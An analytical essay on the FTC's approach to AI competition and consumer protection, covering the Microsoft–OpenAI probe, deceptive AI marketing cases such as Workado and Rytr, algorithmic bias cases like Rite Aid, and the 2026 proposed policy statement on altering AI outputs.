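Microsoft changed its licensing rules in 2019, before the AI boom, and the FTC is mainly investigating whether the company makes Windows, Office and other products harder or more expensive to use on rival clouds. But according to Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026), about a third of the questions the agency sent Microsoft in late 2024 concerned AI. The questions reflected a concern that Microsoft had canceled some of its own AI work after investing in OpenAI, which would have removed a potential competitor.

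In a similar example from the staff report, executives at one unnamed cloud provider agreed in a meeting that it made no sense to "double-spend" on generative AI when the company had already invested in a developer. An investment can reduce competition in this way even if the startup remains independent and does well. But a company may abandon a weak project for ordinary business reasons, and the FTC would have to show that Microsoft's own work could have become a serious competitor.

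Holmes reports in *Microsoft’s AI Software Sales, OpenAI Deal Targeted by FTC Probe* that FTC officials also asked rivals about Microsoft's exclusive right to run OpenAI's models on its cloud and its share of OpenAI's revenue. In early 2026 the agency sent at least six competitors demands for information, which included questions about how Microsoft bundles AI with Windows and Office. The FTC had made no final decision when Bloomberg reported on the demands in February 2026, and it has not announced a complaint since.

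### The market in late 2026

Slaughter's forecast has been more accurate for chips and cloud computing than for models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell frontier models. Amazon and Microsoft own two of the three largest clouds but have not matched those models, so controlling computing power has not been enough to build a leading model.

Chinese companies have added a kind of competition that Slaughter did not mention. They make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run and which are only some months behind the leading models. Two House committee chairmen found in November 2026 that American companies including Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese models, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. A business that dislikes the leading American developers' terms can therefore use a Chinese model instead.

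The partnerships have also become less exclusive. In November 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of computing from Amazon, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion from Microsoft. Both developers can now bargain with more than one supplier, but the new suppliers are among the same three companies that Sitaraman described at the summit.

Nvidia remains the central chip supplier, and some of the strongest competition comes from chips designed by Google and Amazon. If those chips succeed, some of Nvidia's power will shift to the cloud providers. Open-weight models still depend on chips. The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if new US restrictions cut it off from Nvidia chips in overseas data centers, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*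 (2026). Export controls caused that shortage, but it affects Moonshot so badly because good substitutes are scarce.

Leading developers could also agree to limit competition. Some have asked Washington for more safety regulation and for antitrust exemptions that would let them agree on limits to AI development. In September 2026 Ferguson doubted their sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. An exemption could allow a slowdown that no company would risk alone, but it could also help today's leaders protect their position. Officials would have to find a way to permit the slowdown without entrenching those companies.

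## How did she expect the law to deal with false claims and biased decisions?

Slaughter thought the FTC could also protect competition in AI by stopping companies from exaggerating what their products do. According to the FTC's transcript, she said hype drives investment and consumer purchases, and "billions can be lost chasing snake oil" when companies cannot support their promises. She called honest marketing claims "deeply pro-competitive."

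Suppose one company truthfully advertises that its software catches 70% of billing errors, and a competitor falsely advertises 99%. Customers who can't test either product will tend to buy the competitor's. The honest company loses sales, then investors, and may start to exaggerate too.

Two weeks before the summit, at the CES technology show, Slaughter had named deception and privacy as the FTC's main consumer protection concerns about AI, according to Wiley Rein's *CES 2024* (2024). The agency already had the law it needed to address deception, and she believed it should pursue its own approach to privacy without waiting for Congress.

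### Claims without evidence

The FTC brought a case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado advertised that the tool was 98% accurate and worked on many kinds of writing. But the company had trained the model mainly on academic writing, and its accuracy on other material was about 53%, according to Fisher Phillips' *Government Puts AI Companies on Notice About Boastful Advertising*. Guessing would score about 50% on a test in which half the texts came from AI.

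The 98% figure was a specific claim, and a reasonable customer would have expected it to hold for blog posts as well as essays. It was also material, because customers choose a detector for its accuracy, and a teacher might rely on the figure when accusing a student of cheating.

The order bars Workado from advertising the accuracy of its detection products without competent and reliable evidence. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) notes that the standard for such evidence is still developing but will probably involve how a company trained and tested its model. Workado did not have to pay anything, while DoNotPay, which had marketed its chatbot as "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether its work matched a human lawyer's, paid $193,000.

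The FTC continued to pursue companies over their claims about AI products after the change of administration. All five commissioners supported the DoNotPay settlement in September 2024. The Republican majority announced the Workado case in April 2025 and made the order final that August. The same month, the agency sued Air AI, alleging that the company had misled small businesses about how much they could earn with its software. In 2026 the agency reaffirmed that companies need evidence for their claims about AI.

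None of these companies develops a leading general-purpose model, and $193,000 is a small sum beside the billions that Slaughter feared people could lose.

### Rytr and the limits of agreement

Slaughter was in the 3–2 majority in the case against Rytr, which the commissioners announced on the same day as DoNotPay. Rytr sold an AI writing assistant with 43 functions, one of which drafted product reviews. Users entered a few keywords and chose a tone, and the software often added specific details they had not supplied. According to the FTC's *Rytr LLC; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), 24 subscribers each generated more than 10,000 draft reviews.

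The majority alleged that Rytr had given its customers the means to deceive people, and that offering the service was itself unfair. It said the review function had little or no legitimate use. Rytr settled and agreed to stop selling any service for writing reviews, under a 20-year order.

The case fit an idea that Khan had described at the summit. She wanted the FTC to look "upstream" for the company best able to stop a violation, even if someone else had dealt with the victim. Her examples were Walmart, which the FTC had accused of knowingly facilitating payment scams, and internet phone companies that had enabled illegal robocalls.

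In his dissent, Ferguson accepted that a supplier can sometimes be liable for a customer's deception. He traced the rule to a 1922 Supreme Court case about a clothing company that sold falsely labeled wool to retailers who knew the truth. In his view, the FTC could act against an inherently deceptive product, or against a supplier that knew or had reason to know that a customer would use its product illegally. But the complaint did not identify any published review generated with Rytr. He argued that the majority's theory would also make pencils and word processors illegal, and that restricting a writing tool threatened free speech.

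On the unfairness charge, Holyoak argued that the majority had ignored the benefits of a first draft, even an inaccurate one. For example, a customer who saw shedding mentioned in a draft review of a dog shampoo might remember that her dog had actually begun to shed more. She could then correct the draft and publish a more useful review.

The dissenters were right about the missing evidence. The FTC could have investigated the heaviest users and looked for reviews they had posted. But Ferguson's comparison with pencils is weak, because a pencil doesn't make up a customer's experience. It is also hard to think of an honest reason to generate 10,000 reviews. The heaviest users' accounts might have helped the FTC meet Ferguson's test, if it could show that Rytr had noticed them and knew what they were for.

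On December 22, 2025, with Slaughter no longer on the commission, Ferguson and his fellow Republican Mark Meador voted 2–0 to set the Rytr order aside. In its AI Action Plan that July, the White House had directed the FTC to review past orders for undue burdens on AI innovation, and this was the agency's first action under the plan, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the commission largely adopted the reasoning of the two dissents. It found that the complaint did not allege that Rytr knew of any unlawful use, or show that consumers were likely to be harmed. Because Rytr had consented to the original order, no court has ruled on either side's theory.

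The agency also sent companies a letter about its 2024 rule against fake reviews. Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) interprets this as a shift in enforcement from the makers of tools to the people who publish fake reviews. This approach spares honest users of the tools, but the FTC has many more people to find.

### Three routes to bias

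Slaughter also worried that AI could limit people's access to economic opportunities in three ways. A system may be less accurate for some demographic groups, as some facial recognition software has been. Companies or officials may use a system mainly in marginalized communities, so that people there suffer most of its mistakes. A system may also repeat existing economic inequality while appearing neutral.

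Slaughter had covered this subject at greater length before. In a January 2020 speech, she said the FTC could use its unfairness authority "to target algorithmic injustice," according to the trade association CDIA. *Algorithms and Economic Justice* (Slaughter, Kopec and Batal, 2021) described how an algorithm can amplify a problem while giving the impression that the problem doesn't exist.

One of their examples was a hiring tool that Amazon trained on résumés from a mostly male applicant pool. The tool learned to discriminate against women. Engineers tried to correct it, but it kept finding the pattern, and Amazon abandoned it before using it. Another example was the International Baccalaureate, a high school program that canceled its exams during the COVID-19 pandemic and predicted students' scores instead. The formula used each school's past results, which probably hurt strong students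 at schools with weak records. Some students lost scholarships or college places.

Slaughter and her coauthors also thought that good algorithms might reduce human bias. They wanted the FTC to encourage lenders outside the mortgage business to collect demographic data and use it to test their systems for disparities, which are hard to find without knowing applicants' race or sex.

The FTC's December 2023 settlement with Rite Aid covered the first two routes. Between 2012 and 2020, the chain used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to compare shoppers with a database of people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, and that employees followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers. False matches were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian neighborhoods. About 80% of Rite Aid's stores were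 in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores using facial recognition were in other areas.

The resulting ban lasts five years and covers facial recognition used for security. Rite Aid also had to delete the images and any models built from them. The company disputed the allegations and said it had tested the technology in a limited number of stores and stopped years earlier.

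### Is discrimination "unfair"?

Congress has never given the FTC a general law against discrimination to enforce. The agency can enforce the Equal Credit Opportunity Act against many lenders, but other agencies are mainly responsible for discrimination in jobs and housing. The FTC can allege deception only if a company has misled people. For example, the facial recognition company IntelliVision advertised its software as free of racial and gender bias, and the FTC alleged that it lacked adequate evidence for this claim. All five commissioners supported that case in December 2024. If a company promises nothing about bias, the FTC usually has to argue that its conduct is unfair.

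Rejecting a job applicant because of biased software could fit the definition of unfairness. Missing out on a job is a substantial injury, and the applicant could not reasonably avoid it if they did not know that the employer used the software. The FTC would then have to show that the software's benefits did not outweigh the harm.

Critics object that this stretches the statute. Congress wrote separate discrimination laws that specify which groups they protect, what defenses a company has and who enforces them. If any discrimination can be "unfair," the FTC can avoid those limits. Holyoak wrote in August 2024 that it was "no coincidence" that the agency had used this theory only in settlements, where no judge would examine it. In 2023 a federal judge in Texas rejected a similar theory from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, whose statute defines unfairness in nearly the same words.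 That decision does not bind the FTC, but some courts might rule the same way.

The Rite Aid case avoids much of this difficulty. A false accusation of shoplifting injures a customer of any race, so the FTC could base its case on Rite Aid's failure to test and monitor the system. The FTC would find it harder to challenge Slaughter's third route this way. A lender's model may predict defaults accurately and still deny loans mostly to people whose families were poor, and the FTC would have to explain why that is unfair and not just unequal. Political support for such cases has also weakened. In April 2025, Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to discrimination cases based on unequal results without proof of intent.

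### The 2026 proposal on "accuracy"

The FTC's policy statement on state AI laws, proposed on July 1, 2026, could discourage some of the corrections Slaughter wanted companies to make. In Executive Order 14365, Trump had told the agency to issue a statement explaining how Section 5 applies when state laws require companies to alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models. Like Slaughter and Khan, the FTC started from the view that AI has no exemption from Section 5, but it applied the law to a different problem.

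The FTC reasons that AI companies have told consumers, directly or implicitly, that their systems aim for the best and most accurate answer the technology allows. A company that secretly steers its system toward another goal, such as an ideological one, may therefore deceive its users. Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, explains that ordinary mistakes, or "hallucinations," generally do not raise the same concern. A company may also avoid liability by disclosing its goals prominently rather than in fine print.

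According to the proposal, obeying a state law is no defense. The FTC's main example is Colorado's AI law, which legislators revised in May 2026. That law can make AI companies liable for discriminatory results when customers use their systems, and the FTC fears that the companies will distort outputs to protect themselves. The FTC (2026) argues that federal law overrides such a state law where the two conflict.

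The proposal could discourage efforts to reduce bias, as Amazon's abandoned hiring tool shows. Slaughter would have wanted the engineers to stop the tool from penalizing women. Under the proposal, the FTC could ask whether they had put "equity" ahead of accuracy and not told employers. The answer depends on what the tool is meant to predict. The correction makes it less accurate at identifying people like those Amazon hired before, but may make it more accurate at identifying people who would do the job well.

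Three civil liberties groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. They argued that a language model has no neutral, unaltered version for a developer to return to. After initial training, developers must teach the model how to answer questions, and in doing so they judge which answers are good. The groups believe the First Amendment protects those judgments. They compared the proposal to a government order requiring newspapers to either change their editorial practices or print a disclaimer about their ideology. They also warned that a future commission could use the same power over AI systems' answers about vaccines or climate science.

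Ferguson had raised his own free speech objection in the Rytr case, warning the FTC against restricting a product that helps people write. His proposal relies on disclosure, a milder remedy than a ban, but it could affect far more speech than an order against one company's review tool.

TechFreedom, a think tank usually wary of regulation, published a more sympathetic critique by a former head of the FTC's policy planning office. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026) agreed that hidden goals can deceive consumers and that a company's motive doesn't matter, but he thought the FTC had assumed what it needed to prove. The FTC cited slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner," which few customers would take as a promise about how a company trains its model. It also cited a report that users accept AI answers without checking them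 more than 90% of the time, which may show that they trust the systems but not what goals they expect the systems to have.

Sayyed also found the proposal one-sided. Its examples of deception concern goals such as equity, but it exempts some undisclosed limits on outputs, including those for cybersecurity. Yet a user also does not get what she asked for when the system refuses her request for safety reasons. He thought the FTC should treat all hidden goals alike unless it had evidence that consumers expected some and not others.

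His argument about Colorado is especially persuasive. If disclosure prevents deception, as the FTC itself says, a company can adjust its system to comply with Colorado's law and tell customers about the change. It then obeys both state and federal law, so there is no conflict for federal law to resolve.

Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) compared the proposal to the FTC's 1978 attempt to limit television advertising of sugary foods to children. At the time, *The Washington Post* accused the agency of trying to become a "great national nanny," and Congress cut back its powers. Critics of Slaughter's broad view of unfairness could cite the same episode.

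The comment period closed on July 31, and the FTC has not announced a final version. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) points out that policy statements are normally the least binding guidance an agency can issue. A final one therefore could not cancel Colorado's law by itself, and a court would have to decide whether federal law overrides it. Until then, a company risks an FTC investigation if it corrects its model for bias without telling customers, and it may face liability in Colorado if it leaves the bias in place.
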